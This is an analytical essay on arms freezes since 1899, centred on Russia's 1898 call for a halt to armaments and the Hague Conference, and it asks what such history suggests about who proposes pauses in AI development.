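# Arms freezes proposed by trailing powers since 1899, and what they suggest about who proposes AI pauses

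## What an arms freeze is, and what it means to be behind

An arms freeze is an agreement to stop increasing or improving a weapon or technology while keeping what already exists. The suspicion that rivals propose freezes because they are behind goes back at least to 1898, when Russia called for a halt to new armaments and several governments read the call as an attempt to stop competitors Russia could not afford to match. If the suspicion is generally right, leaders have some reason to discount such proposals, but if it is wrong, they may be rejecting agreements that would have served them. Whether it is right depends heavily on what "freeze" and "behind" mean, and people use both words loosely.

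A freeze is a form of arms control. Perkovich's *No Losers* quotes the classic definition of arms control by the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who describe it as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Under this definition the parties remain rivals, so an offer to cooperate need not be friendly.

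### What a freeze stops and what it allows

The thesaurus used to index United Nations documents defines *Nuclear Freeze* narrowly, as limiting nuclear weapons to the levels existing at a given date, for an indefinite or agreed period. This covers only the number of weapons. Randall Forsberg, the American researcher whose 1980 memorandum started that decade's freeze campaign, proposed a much broader freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear warheads and the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

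Even so, a lot of activity would have continued. Under the plan as the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* describes it, each side could repair aging missiles and bombers with new parts or replace them with new ones of the same type. New submarines could replace old ones if they carried existing missiles. Tritium, a component of thermonuclear weapons, has a half-life of about 12 years, so reactors could keep making it, but only enough to maintain the existing stock. Maintenance is hard to distinguish from modernization. Aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs posed a particular problem, and supporters of the freeze variously proposed allowing only conventional versions, allowing one-for-one replacement, or leaving the aircraft out and controlling the warheads.

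A moratorium is a freeze on an activity, such as testing a weapon, for a stated time or until some condition holds. The United Nations thesaurus treats "nuclear moratorium" as a synonym for "nuclear freeze", but the distinction is useful because a moratorium includes terms for ending it. In 1984, for instance, the US Democratic Party promised moratoria on several kinds of weapons test for a fixed period during negotiations, and only as long as the Soviet Union did the same. One side can also declare a moratorium alone. The United States and Russia each did so for nuclear tests before the test-ban treaty of 1996, according to *How to control?*, a chapter of an online arms control course.

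Several other arrangements are easy to confuse with a freeze:

- A reduction takes existing weapons away. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) went from about 31,000 and 40,000 nuclear warheads to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each, by Perkovich's count.
- A fixed ratio sets the relation between two forces, whatever their size. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the United States ten tons of battleship for every six of Japan's.
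- A ban on use restricts what a state does with its weapons and leaves the arsenal alone. India and Pakistan negotiated an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's declared civilian nuclear facilities.
- A ban on new types keeps out weapons that nobody has yet deployed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the testing and deployment of "exotic" missile defenses, though it allowed research that stopped short of testing.

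A freeze also sets a ratio, but it uses the one the two sides already have on the day it starts. Negotiators therefore argue over the date, or over whether to have a freeze at all, rather than over the number as they do when negotiating a ratio.

Arms controllers also distinguish quantitative limits, which cap numbers or spending, from qualitative limits, which ban new or better types. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, was mainly quantitative. It limited each side to 700 deployed delivery vehicles, 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers. Forsberg's freeze was both quantitative and qualitative, which made it "comprehensive". Partial freezes are more common, and the National Academies count the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s among them. Forsberg's supporters objected that under a partial freeze the competition would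 continue, or even speed up, in whatever the agreement didn't limit.

### Two ways of being behind

If an older bakery sells 300 loaves a day, down from 400 a year ago, and a newer one on the same street sells 250, up from 100, the older bakery leads in current sales. But a bank deciding where to lend might well prefer the newer one because it is catching up.

When a freeze is proposed, the leading power is the side that has more, or better, of whatever the freeze would limit. The trailing power has less. "Falling behind" and "catching up" describe how the gap is changing, and either power can be losing ground. So the claim that freezes come from "states that are behind" could refer to a state with a small force that cannot keep pace, one with a large force that is losing its lead, or one with a small force that is growing fast. The last would seem to have the least reason to ask for a halt.

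Rivals make different forecasts of how the balance of power will shift, even if they could, at least in principle, check who is ahead today. The historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), notes that two adversaries may accept the same limit because each expects the long run to favor itself. According to *How to control?*, a state may also adopt a unilateral limit to buy time, keeping an opponent from arming until the state's own capabilities have grown enough to make lifting the limit worthwhile. The balance can also keep shifting after both sides have signed an agreement, and Perkovich argues that when it comes to favor one party heavily, the other becomes interested in cheating or leaving.

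How far behind a state is also depends on the measure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, distinguishes three measures that people tend to confuse. The capability gap is the distance between the two sides' systems. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and still stay ahead.

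Two followers equally far behind in capability can need very different amounts of time to catch up. Gan uses the AI Futures Project forecasting group's assumption that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In the fitted model, 81 percent of the follower's progress at first comes from the spread of the leader's work. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn from the leader, so progress slows. The model also lets computing power keep growing while both sides pause. A follower that broke the agreement after one year would therefore catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, although the capability gap had not changed. These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of any real country's position, but the general point seems sound that a pause can shorten the time a follower needs to catch up without narrowing the capability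 gap.

### Why rank is hard to establish

Observers often disagree even about which side is currently ahead. In the early 1980s, American supporters and opponents of a nuclear freeze disagreed about whether the United States or the Soviet Union was ahead. The Soviet Union had more strategic missiles, and its land-based missiles were larger and more numerous. The United States had more warheads in total, because its submarines and bombers carried so many. It also had more intercontinental bombers, with much larger payloads, and a substantial lead in small, accurate cruise missiles. Supporters of the freeze concluded that the two arsenals were at parity overall.

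Officials in the Reagan administration said that the United States was dangerously inferior and that a freeze would lock it into that position. Some critics of the freeze held that the Soviet Union led on every static measure except the total number of warheads, which is hard to reconcile with the bomber figures that supporters cited. But a better count would not have settled the disagreement, because part of it was about quality. Critics worried most that accurate Soviet missiles might destroy American missiles in their silos. Geography also mattered, because the Soviet Union had some 600 intermediate-range missiles in Europe that could strike American allies, and the United States had nothing comparable there. The National Academies also record that freeze supporters replied that each country could already destroy the other's cities many times over, which makes the whole ranking seem irrelevant.

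Which power is ahead can also depend on whether we measure funding or future capacity. Around 1969 the heads of the US Defense Department believed that American strengths in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce missile defenses far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. By that fall they also doubted that Congress would pay for more than two sites, so the United States risked falling behind in the defenses it bought despite its lead in technology. According to Maurer, these officials, who had wanted a large system, then began to favor strict limits on both sides.

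Newer technology makes such comparisons harder. A missile may carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and computer code may be used to spy or to attack an adversary's forces. Perkovich argues that as such capabilities multiply, it gets difficult to judge what balance would persuade leaders that they could not win a war. Among three or more rivals, a force that looks adequate against one may look threatening to another.

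Which country is behind in AI, and by how much, also depends on what is measured. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023, a result that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites. In *The Race to What?* (2026), an essay on US-Chinese competition, the commentator Bauschard asks why model capabilities should count as decisive while energy, manufacturing and engineering talent get less attention. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to measure the American lead as an open research question, and its plan for a pause depends on the answer. The United States could stop alone for a while if its lead were large enough, but would otherwise need China to stop at the same time.

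Anyone who explains offers by the proposer's rank can choose among numbers, quality, money and future capacity, and can usually find one measure on which the proposer trailed and another on which it led. Measuring rank only by what the offer would have limited narrows that choice. Some room for interpretation remains, because a government acts on the rank it believes it has, and its rival may see the matter differently.

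### Three views of who proposes

Maurer distinguishes three purposes that states pursue through arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. Only advantage ties an offer closely to the proposer's position, and it could do so from either end of the ranking. That leaves three views of where offers to freeze come from:

1. Offers come from behind: trailing powers propose freezes to stop the leader from adding to its advantage.
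2. Offers come from the front: leading powers propose freezes to keep a lead that they might otherwise lose.
3. Rank explains little: governments propose freezes mainly because of money, politics or fear, wherever they happen to stand.

Each view has some plausibility even before any cases are examined. A state that cannot win a race has an obvious interest in ending it, while a state that is content with the present order has an interest in preserving it. NIPP (2025), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls the United States a status quo power that values stability and says that its adversaries work against that stability. In support of the view that rank explains little, *How to control?* observes that it is often unclear whether a state limits itself out of real concern about arms or because of technical and financial trouble. It also lists ethical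 and political reasons.

The views are also more compatible than they look. Maurer's main finding is that governments usually want several things at once. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then US national security adviser, described the aim of talks with the Soviet Union as an agreement that would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Kissinger wanted both stability and advantage from the same treaty, so singling out one as the real motive would be artificial.

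Counting who made the offers is also not enough. In a contest between two unequal rivals, every offer comes from the leader or the trailer, so a handful of offers from trailing powers could easily be chance. The offers that become public are probably also a skewed sample. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that a government that seems too eager to negotiate invites the other side to demand concessions. A trailing power that badly wants a freeze may therefore keep quiet. Better evidence would come from what governments said in private about their own prospects, and from whether they dropped or renewed their proposals once the balance shifted.

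Calls since 2023 to slow or pause AI provide a new test of the three views. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This was a call for a moratorium, as defined above. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made a looser proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) asked companies and governments to slow the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which he calls "pacing", and said this did not mean halting training.

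Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing need not end the United States' lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarked that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. China, whose models trail America's, rejected the essay within days through its foreign ministry (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). This seems to count against the idea that trailing powers are the ones who propose freezes. But Amodei runs a company and does not speak for the US government, so it is unclear whether the relevant rank is Anthropic's among AI companies or America's among states.

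## Russia's 1898 call for a freeze and the Hague Conference of 1899

In 1898 Russia had the largest army in Europe but lagged in an important weapon, because its field guns were out of date. Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament* reproduces figures from the Russian government's official newspaper, which put the country's peacetime army at more than a million men, compared with 589,000 for France, 585,000 for Germany and 365,000 for Austria-Hungary. In August of that year, Tsar Nicholas II invited the other powers to discuss a halt to the growth of armaments. The invitation grew out of a much smaller idea that concerned only field guns and one rival.

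### The new field guns

Field guns of the time jumped backward with every shot, so the crew had to aim again before firing the next one. French army engineers solved this problem in the mid-1890s with the 75mm gun. *The Field Artillery Revolution and the European Military Balance, 1890-1914* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how the barrel slid back more than a meter along a cradle while the carriage stayed still, and how a brake using fluid and compressed air absorbed the shock and returned the barrel to its place. Even the early prototypes could fire up to 22 rounds a minute without moving. The older French gun typically rolled back a meter or two and fired once every five minutes.

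France built the 75mm gun in secret. The government paid for production from an account supposedly for demolishing the fortifications of Paris, and it did not show the gun to the public until 14 July 1899. It also delayed deployment until Germany had committed to a new gun, the FK 96, at a cost of 140 million marks. The FK 96 fired five to nine rounds a minute but still jumped when fired, so it wasn't a true quick-firing gun. The Russian War Ministry wrongly assumed that Germany had adopted one, and probably thought Russia was further behind Germany than it was.

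In February 1898, General Aleksei Kuropatkin, Russia's new war minister, briefed the Tsar on the French and German guns. He estimated that adopting quick-firing guns would cost Russia 130 million roubles. *Rosja a sprawa ograniczenia zbrojeń na konferencji haskiej w 1907 r* (Brzeziński, 1981) gives 120 million, citing documents that a Soviet journal published in 1932. At the exchange rate of the time, 130 million roubles was about £14 million, or about 45 percent of the Russian army's 1898 budget as Econlib lists it. Russia was already spending heavily on its navy and a military build-up in East Asia, and was finding it harder to borrow.

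Kuropatkin put the cost for Austria-Hungary, Russia's rival in the Balkans, at 100 million roubles. This was a smaller sum but a heavier burden, at least 60 percent of the Austro-Hungarian army's yearly budget. He therefore had some reason to hope that Vienna would be glad to avoid the expense too.

### From a deal with Austria-Hungary to a general limit

Kuropatkin proposed that the two empires agree not to replace their field guns for ten years. He also wanted them to ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute. Russia's existing guns fired one round a minute and the model it was developing fired six, so the ban would have allowed modest improvement but ruled out Russia's own next gun.

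Kuropatkin reasoned that if both empires bought new guns, their relative strength would not change and both would be poorer. He told the foreign minister, Mikhail Muravyov, that once one power introduced such a weapon, every other would have to copy it "feverishly". He wanted the two empires, both of them trailing, to stay out of a race that neither could comfortably afford. He wasn't trying to stop the powers that were ahead, France and Germany. France was an ally, and he did not suggest an agreement with Germany.

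Muravyov objected that keeping their old guns would put Russia and Austria-Hungary at a disadvantage against everyone else, and that Germany, as Austria-Hungary's ally, would resist the arrangement. He also thought experience showed that it was almost impossible to stop inventions from spreading. Limits on soldiers and budgets seemed more practical because governments could monitor them more easily, and they might benefit Russia more than its rivals because its standing army was so large. The proposal thus changed from a pause in field guns, which would have spared Russia the cost of catching up, to a cap on troops, which would have preserved its advantage.

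The finance minister, Sergei Witte, later gave himself a larger part in the story. An early version appears in *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907), an article in New Zealand's Wairarapa Age that drew on the London Daily Telegraph's St. Petersburg correspondent. By this account, Muravyov showed Witte a memorandum from Kuropatkin around Easter 1898. Witte objected that Austria-Hungary was sure to refuse, which would discredit both Russia and the minister who had made the offer. He also objected that other governments would take the offer as evidence that Russia was in financial trouble.

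Witte gave a friend a fuller version of the second objection. The Austrians might conclude that Russia was nearly bankrupt, in which case their best response would be to make it spend money on guns. Or they might suspect that Russia was saving for a secret undertaking against them. Witte suggested addressing the proposal to all the powers instead, which would avoid singling anyone out. A council of ministers then rejected Kuropatkin's plan and approved a draft circular that Muravyov had brought.

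The accounts agree that Kuropatkin's idea came first and that his colleagues found it unworkable, but they differ on who widened it. Stevenson relies on Kuropatkin's diary and on Russian government papers, in which Muravyov argues for a broader limit. Witte, who despised Muravyov, gave his account years later, when he was out of office. The papers are probably more reliable, though Witte may well have made similar points in conversation.

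On 24 August 1898 Muravyov handed a note to every foreign representative in St. Petersburg. He proposed a conference on how to secure peace and limit "the progressive enlargement of present armaments". In Econlib's text of the note, he complained that countries were spending millions on weapons that a single new discovery could make worthless the next day. This was Kuropatkin's problem in general terms, but Muravyov named no weapon, number or date. He said the Tsar's chief object was to "plant the germ that he desired to see fructify".

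The details came in a second circular on 11 January 1899, in which Muravyov listed eight subjects for the conference:

1. A fixed term during which no state would increase its land or naval forces or its military budgets, and a discussion of how to reduce them later.
2. A ban on new firearms of any kind in armies and navies, and on more powerful explosives and powders.
3. Limits on the use in land war of the most powerful existing explosives, and a ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons.
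4. A ban on submarine torpedo boats in naval war, and an agreement to build no more warships with rams.
5. The extension to naval war of the Geneva Convention of 1864, which protected wounded soldiers.
6. Neutral status for boats that rescue the shipwrecked during or after a battle.
7. A revision of the declaration on the laws of war that a conference in Brussels had drawn up in 1874 and that states had never ratified.
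8. Acceptance in principle of mediation and optional arbitration.

Only the first four points dealt with arms. The first was a quantitative freeze, and the other three would have barred new weapons or restricted especially destructive ones. Muravyov did not mention quick-firing field guns, although a broad reading of the second point could include them. He excluded all questions about political relations between states and the order established by existing treaties, so no one could use the conference to dispute Europe's borders.

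### Why Russia made the offer

The discussion clearly began with money. The historian Carlton Hayes, whom Econlib quotes, argued that Witte pushed the Tsar into the initiative for financial reasons, at a time when Russia's finances were "strained to the utmost". Witte later described the plan as a ruse to get Austria-Hungary to discuss disarmament instead of buying guns. He also seems to have disliked military spending in general, and he attributed the prosperity of the United States to its freedom from militarism. So Witte probably had more than one reason for supporting the offer, even though he gave the most cynical account of it.

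Better evidence comes from reports written at the time by Moulin, the French military attaché in St. Petersburg, which Luntinen (1984) quotes and summarizes in *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914*. On 8 September 1898, two weeks after the first circular, Moulin wrote to Paris that Kuropatkin had started planning new artillery, that the cost had horrified Witte, and that Witte and other ministers had then welcomed the Tsar's proposal enthusiastically. Russia would save immense sums if other powers could be persuaded to give up their lead in military technology.

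Moulin also reported a calculation by Viktor Sakharov, the chief of the general staff. Sakharov reckoned that Russia's offensive power would grow considerably if it could move part of the money it spent on its large standing army into strategic railways. Because its railways were poor, Russia took longer than Germany or Austria-Hungary to mobilize and concentrate its army, so more track might well have been worth more to it than more soldiers. This is an early example of substitution, in which a state moves money from what an agreement limits to what the agreement leaves unrestricted. Russia could have complied with a limit on troops while becoming more dangerous to its neighbors.

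It is unclear how much the calculation mattered. Sakharov's savings depended on cutting the number of men under arms, but the Russian program asked only for a halt to increases and left reductions for later. Moulin also had a reason to stress the calculation, because French leaders were worried that their ally had gone soft and he was trying to show them that the Russian generals were as serious about war as ever. His letter is good evidence that some officers saw a military advantage in the plan, but weaker evidence that they devised it for that purpose.

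The Tsar's own beliefs are harder to assess. He had met Ivan Bloch, a Polish economist and president of the Warsaw chamber of commerce, and had been reading his six-volume study, *The Future War*. Bloch argued that artillery had become 12 to 15 times more powerful since 1870. He expected the next great war to be long, with neither side able to win. People would hoard gold, and creditors would be unable to collect debts. Sea trade would stop, so countries that imported food would starve, and Russia and Austria-Hungary would be unable to export. Hunger among workers would then threaten winners and losers alike with revolution. General staffs expected a short war with one decisive battle and did not take his predictions seriously.

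Hucker (2015), in *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy*, calls Bloch's work the book that inspired the Tsar's invitation. Luntinen goes further and writes that Nicholas adopted Bloch's ideas and made his ministers adopt them too. But the surviving papers start with Kuropatkin's cost estimate, to which the Tsar was receptive, so Bloch's influence does not explain where the plan came from. It could explain why Nicholas liked the plan, and perhaps why he was happy to see a technical bargain turn into an appeal to the whole world.

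Stevenson reports that the Foreign Ministry, for its part, hoped to make expansion in East Asia easier by advertising Russia's peaceful intentions. Russia had just sent a squadron to Port Arthur in China and obtained a lease there, over Witte's protests. Brzeziński adds that Russian diplomats wanted to stop the growth of the German and Austro-Hungarian armies and reduce the importance of the British navy. These aims would make the final proposal much more competitive than Kuropatkin's original.

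The timing also counts against the simplest version of the financial explanation, in which Russia called the conference to avoid buying guns. In the summer of 1898, around the time the circular went out, the War Ministry gave up on the saving that had prompted the discussion and decided that Russia would have to adopt quick-firing guns. It warned that rearming "will cause us great difficulty" because of the expense and the limited capacity of Russian factories, but it saw no alternative.

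Historians therefore differ less about the facts than about whom to emphasize. Hayes focuses on Witte and the budget, and Luntinen on the Tsar. Istyagin, a Russian historian who used new archive material, emphasizes what he regards as an unprecedented alliance between Russian diplomacy and the international peace movement. Stevenson's account seems the most convincing because in it the motive changes as the proposal passes from one ministry to the next. Kuropatkin wanted to save money on guns, and by August the Foreign Ministry was looking for a general advantage. The Tsar may have sincerely believed in the resulting proposal.

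### How the other powers read the offer

Most governments first considered what the offer might do to their own strongest weapon. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany focused more on Russia's weakness. He dismissed the proposal as an attempt to reduce the "heavy drain on the resources" of an empire that could not keep pace with the other powers. He said he would go along with the "conference comedy" but keep his dagger at his side during the waltz. He was right that the plan originated in Russia's money problems. According to Luntinen, German officers feared losing the substantial privileges they had gained since 1871, and many Germans relied on the army to teach workers discipline and Poles the German language.

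In its part of the official instructions to the British delegates, which Hucker describes, the War Office wrote that Britain had to be absolutely sure the talks were not a ruse to reduce its naval strength so that other European powers could form "a coalition" against it. The War Office also argued that better weapons were good for peace because they made wars shorter. By its count, there were 77 years of war and 23 of peace in the fourteenth century, compared with 21 years of war and 78 of peace so far in the nineteenth.

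The fear of a coalition had some basis, because France and Russia were allies and both were rivals of Britain. But judging by the budgets Econlib lists, a simple freeze would probably have suited Britain. It spent 554 million francs a year on its navy, while France spent 287 million and Russia 179 million, so a freeze at those levels would have preserved its lead over the two allies combined. The danger to Britain was a reduction, or a limit that let the others catch up first.

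British diplomats were as unenthusiastic as the soldiers. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister and foreign secretary, thought it would be "a very arduous task" to find a formula that all the powers would accept. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office called the Tsar's appeal "silly rubbish". The British public was much more enthusiastic. The journalist W. T. Stead organized a national campaign for the conference, and an international league of women collected more than a million signatures in favor of the Tsar's initiative. This public support helps explain why governments that had no intention of limiting their arms still sent delegates.

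France was formally allied with Russia and had the best field gun in Europe, the 75mm. Its leaders were among those most alarmed by the proposal, and Russia had not consulted them. The Russians later explained that Germany and its partners would have rejected any proposal that seemed to come from the Franco-Russian alliance. Kuropatkin traveled to Paris to limit the damage. By his account, the army chiefs, the war minister and President Félix Faure feared that Russia, to avoid paying for new guns, would deprive France of the 75mm and of its chance to reconquer Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken in 1871.

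The French government praised the Tsar in public, but Luntinen cites newspapers that saw either Russian treachery or blind acceptance of a suggestion from the Kaiser, the Tsar's cousin, who liked to influence him. The Times of London remarked with some malice that France would "stand alone in her inability to adhere" to its ally's plans. Kuropatkin assured his hosts that Russia wanted to limit arms, not abolish them, and France agreed to attend on that basis.

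French suspicion was reasonable given how little the French government knew. A freeze that counted the 75mm gun as an existing weapon would have protected the French lead by stopping Germany from copying the gun. But a cap of three rounds a minute for every country would have eliminated that lead. Muravyov's first circular could have meant either. The terms therefore mattered much more to France than whether Russia was sincere.

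The United States accepted the invitation quickly, although officials in Washington had no interest in limiting armaments. American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation* records that some influential Americans suspected the invitation was connected to their country's recent victory over Spain. Americans also remarked that their army was no burden and that their navy could not, "of course", be diminished. Officials became more interested when Russia added arbitration and the laws of war to the program, and Secretary of State John Hay told the delegates to propose a permanent international court.

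Several smaller or weaker countries had territorial reasons for caution. Denmark still hoped to recover Schleswig and Holstein, Italian newspapers wanted Trieste and the Trentino, and a Serbian paper promised to support disarmament once Serbia had received what belonged to it. These countries were trailing powers by almost any measure, but a freeze did not appeal to them because they wanted to change borders that stronger states had drawn.

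### What happened to the proposals

Representatives of 26 governments met at The Hague on 18 May 1899. The German jurist Wehberg, in *Limitation of Armaments*, reproduces the Russian drafts, which were more specific than anything Muravyov had written. Colonel Gilinsky presented the terms for armies:

- For five years, no state would increase the number of troops that it kept in its home territory in peacetime.
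- The powers would, if possible, agree on what those numbers were, leaving out colonial troops.
- For the same five years, no state would increase its military budget.

Captain Scheine proposed a looser arrangement for navies. Governments would fix their naval budgets for three years and publish in advance the total tonnage of the warships they meant to build, the number of officers and men, and spending on coastal fortifications. They would not have to reveal the types of ship. Scheine added that governments could set the limit somewhat above their current budgets, and that Russia would set its own about 10 percent higher. So Russia wanted room to expand its navy before the limit took effect, which lends some support to the British suspicion.

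The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, gave the main reply on armies. He argued that a country's strength depended on much more than the number of its soldiers, including education, length of service, the obligations of former soldiers, fortresses and the railway system. An international agreement, he said, could not freeze one of these elements and ignore the rest. He had identified the gap that Sakharov's calculation relied on, whether or not he knew of the calculation.

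He also objected to leaving colonial troops out of the freeze. Some armies stationed outside the mother country were close enough to fight in a European war, and countries overseas could hardly limit their own forces while the colonial armies that threatened them remained free to grow. His last argument was that German law already provided for a continuous increase in the army until 1902 or 1903, so Germany could not hold its numbers steady for even two years in a row. This was probably the most candid part of the speech, since Germany had a smaller army than Russia and a freeze would have stopped its enlargement halfway.

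Baron Bildt of Sweden and Norway objected that the Russian draft treated armies that had finished modernizing the same as armies that were out of date or still changing, a problem that affects any freeze. The Swedish and Norwegian armies were still changing, so a five-year halt would have held them where they were, while better organized armies would have kept what they had already achieved.

The conference rejected Gilinsky's draft. The naval draft failed too, after delegates from Britain, France, the United States, Portugal and other countries said governments could not bind their parliaments on future budgets. Wehberg notes that several leading jurists later considered this reasoning false.

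The delegates then turned to types of weapon. The table shows how six of the powers voted on the main proposals, according to Wehberg.

| Proposal | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new types of rifle for five years | For | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Fixed limits on rifle weight, caliber and rate of fire | For | Against | Against | Against | Abstained | Against |
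| No automatic rifles | For | Against | Against | Against | Abstained | Against |
| No improvements to field guns for a set period | Not in favor | Not in favor | Not in favor | Not in favor | Not in favor | Not in favor |
| No high-explosive shells for field guns | For | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| No radical changes to naval guns | For | Against | Against | Against | Not listed | Against |
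| No submarine torpedo boats | Abstained | If unanimous | Against | If unanimous | Against | Against |
| No warships with rams | Abstained | Against | Against | If unanimous | For | If unanimous |

Russia was almost alone among the major powers in supporting limits on rifles and shells. Its allies in these votes were mostly small or weak states such as the Netherlands, Persia, Siam and Bulgaria. Some of them wanted a freeze only if they could catch up first. Bulgaria supported the halt to new rifles on condition that every state could still adopt the most advanced model in use anywhere. Serbia voted against that proposal but for a later Dutch version that let countries replace antiquated rifles with existing models.

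The vote on field guns is the most surprising, since Kuropatkin had originally wanted to limit field guns. The president asked whether a ban on improvements would still allow every country to adopt the best guns already in use. Only the United States, Belgium, Italy, Persia, Serbia and Siam said yes. When the delegates then voted on the ban itself, no country supported it, including Russia. Without a right to catch up, the ban would have left Russia with guns that fired once a minute and France with the 75mm. Russia had also decided to buy new guns by then, so it had little reason to push for the ban.

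Russia also abstained on submarines and rams, both of which it had put on the program. Gross von Schwarzhoff kept finding practical faults in the Russian drafts. The proposed minimum weight for rifles, for example, was higher than the weight of several rifles already in service, including Germany's, so a measure meant to prevent change would have forced some countries to change their rifles. An American officer, Captain Crozier, pointed out that a more powerful gunpowder might burn at a lower temperature and make guns last longer. Banning it could therefore cost money, when Russia said it wanted to save money.

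Admiral Sir John Fisher, the British naval delegate, opposed limits on naval guns. He said that small nations relied on the quality of their equipment and would not readily give up new inventions. He also argued that restrictions would put what he called civilized nations at a disadvantage in wars against "savage peoples", and that nobody could supervise them effectively. The first argument was a little odd coming from an admiral of the world's largest navy, but the last was serious, because none of the Russian drafts provided for inspection.

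Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate and a famous writer on sea power, took a similar position on shells that spread poison gas. He saw no reason for states to give up an untried weapon that might prove no crueler than existing ones. The United States did not sign the ban.

The conference adopted a resolution and formal, non-binding wishes (*voeux*) instead of a limit. The delegates resolved that restricting military spending was "extremely desirable for the increase of the material and moral welfare of mankind". One wish, which Brzeziński credits to the French delegate Léon Bourgeois, was that governments should study the possibility of an agreement on armed forces and war budgets. Another was that they should study new types and calibers of rifles and naval guns.

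The conference did agree on three declarations, which banned asphyxiating gases, expanding "dum-dum" bullets and, for five years, launching projectiles and explosives from balloons. These were mainly bans on use, and none limited the size of armies or the guns they chiefly relied on. The delegates also agreed on rules for land warfare and set up a permanent court of arbitration, which by the end had attracted much more interest than arms limits.

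### Russia's own quick-firing gun

Russia had started looking for a new gun before the conference met. It approached Krupp in Germany and Saint-Chamond and Schneider in France, but chose a design from Putilov, Russia's largest private arms firm. Witte, who by his own account had worried about revealing Russia's poverty, told the Germans that the country could afford to rearm. Kuropatkin told the French that he could wait no longer, at least for his front-line troops.

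The Tsar accepted this. Stevenson, drawing partly on a 1974 article by the historian Dan Morrill, describes the advice Nicholas received from his family. His uncle, Grand Duke Alexei, thought that armaments guaranteed peace and that Russia could pay for them. His mother and his wife also favored the new weapons. Nicholas agreed that Russia must not seem unable to keep up in the arms competition. The Kaiser and others had read the offer of a freeze as a sign of weakness, and avoiding that impression became a reason for Russia to rearm.

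The first result was the 76mm M1900. Instead of a hydraulic brake, it had a crude set of rubber rings along the trail, the rear part of the carriage, to absorb the recoil. France seems not to have shared the secrets of the 75mm even with its ally. Kuropatkin feared that the carriage was unstable but rushed the gun into production anyway. Its successor, the M1902, had a hydraulic system, but it often broke down and fired only ten rounds a minute. The guns still lacked shields and panoramic sights in the winter of 1908 to 1909, and Russia did not finish re-equipping its artillery until after 1911. By then it had changed its mind about arms limits. It had kept them off its program for the second Hague conference in 1907 because it needed to rebuild after losing a war to Japan.

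Austria-Hungary moved even more slowly. It first added a spur to the tail of its existing gun, which still had no recoil brake or shield. In 1906 the chief of the German general staff warned his Austrian counterpart that the gun was outdated. The army got reasonably modern field guns only after 1909, and not many of them. Even without an agreement, Austria-Hungary took about as long to rearm as the ten-year pause Kuropatkin had asked for in 1898.

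## The view that trailing powers propose freezes to stop the leader

Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed Russia's 1898 offer as coming from an empire that could not keep pace. This was an early version of a view that many American strategists and officials have held since 1945. They reason that a state which cannot match its rival's next weapon loses nothing by offering to ban it. If the rival accepts, it gives up a weapon it could have had, while the proposer gives up one it was not going to have soon anyway. If the rival refuses, the proposer can still present itself as more peaceful. On this view, the offer is a sign of weakness, and the leader should refuse it and continue developing the weapon.

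### The argument and the people who make it

An offer to ban a weapon is evidence of weakness only if weak states make such offers more often than strong ones. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival cannot match a new weapon. If rivals that cannot match it propose a ban 80 percent of the time, and rivals that can match it do so 40 percent of the time, an offer should raise the leader's estimate to about 67 percent. But if both kinds of rival propose bans equally often, perhaps because bans are popular abroad, an offer should not change the leader's estimate.

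Even a leading power that is sure its rival is weak needs another reason to refuse a freeze. It has to weigh what it would gain from having the weapon alone for some years against what it would lose once the rival caught up or found a way around it, so the length of its lead matters as much as the size.

The best-known theory behind the view comes from Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that arms control has never worked because it cannot work. Bauer's *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms* summarizes his central idea, which he called the arms control paradox, as the claim that arms control is possible only when states don't need it. In this theory, the hostility that makes a limit desirable also makes each side unwilling to accept one that would constrain it.

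Gray's paradox is about hostility between states, not their rank. But it implies that if a hostile government will not accept a limit that hurts it, any limit it proposes probably hurts only the other side. Gray was also skeptical of limits that strong states impose on weaker ones. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), he compared the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a Roman emperor's ban, in the year 455, on selling arms to barbarians.

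Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that adversaries use negotiations to restrain the American programs that cause them the most trouble, while leaving as much room as possible for their own. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, restates Gray's case and applies the argument to Russia and China. Trachtenberg expects both countries to reject any meaningful limit on their own buildups because they hope to use those buildups to displace the United States.

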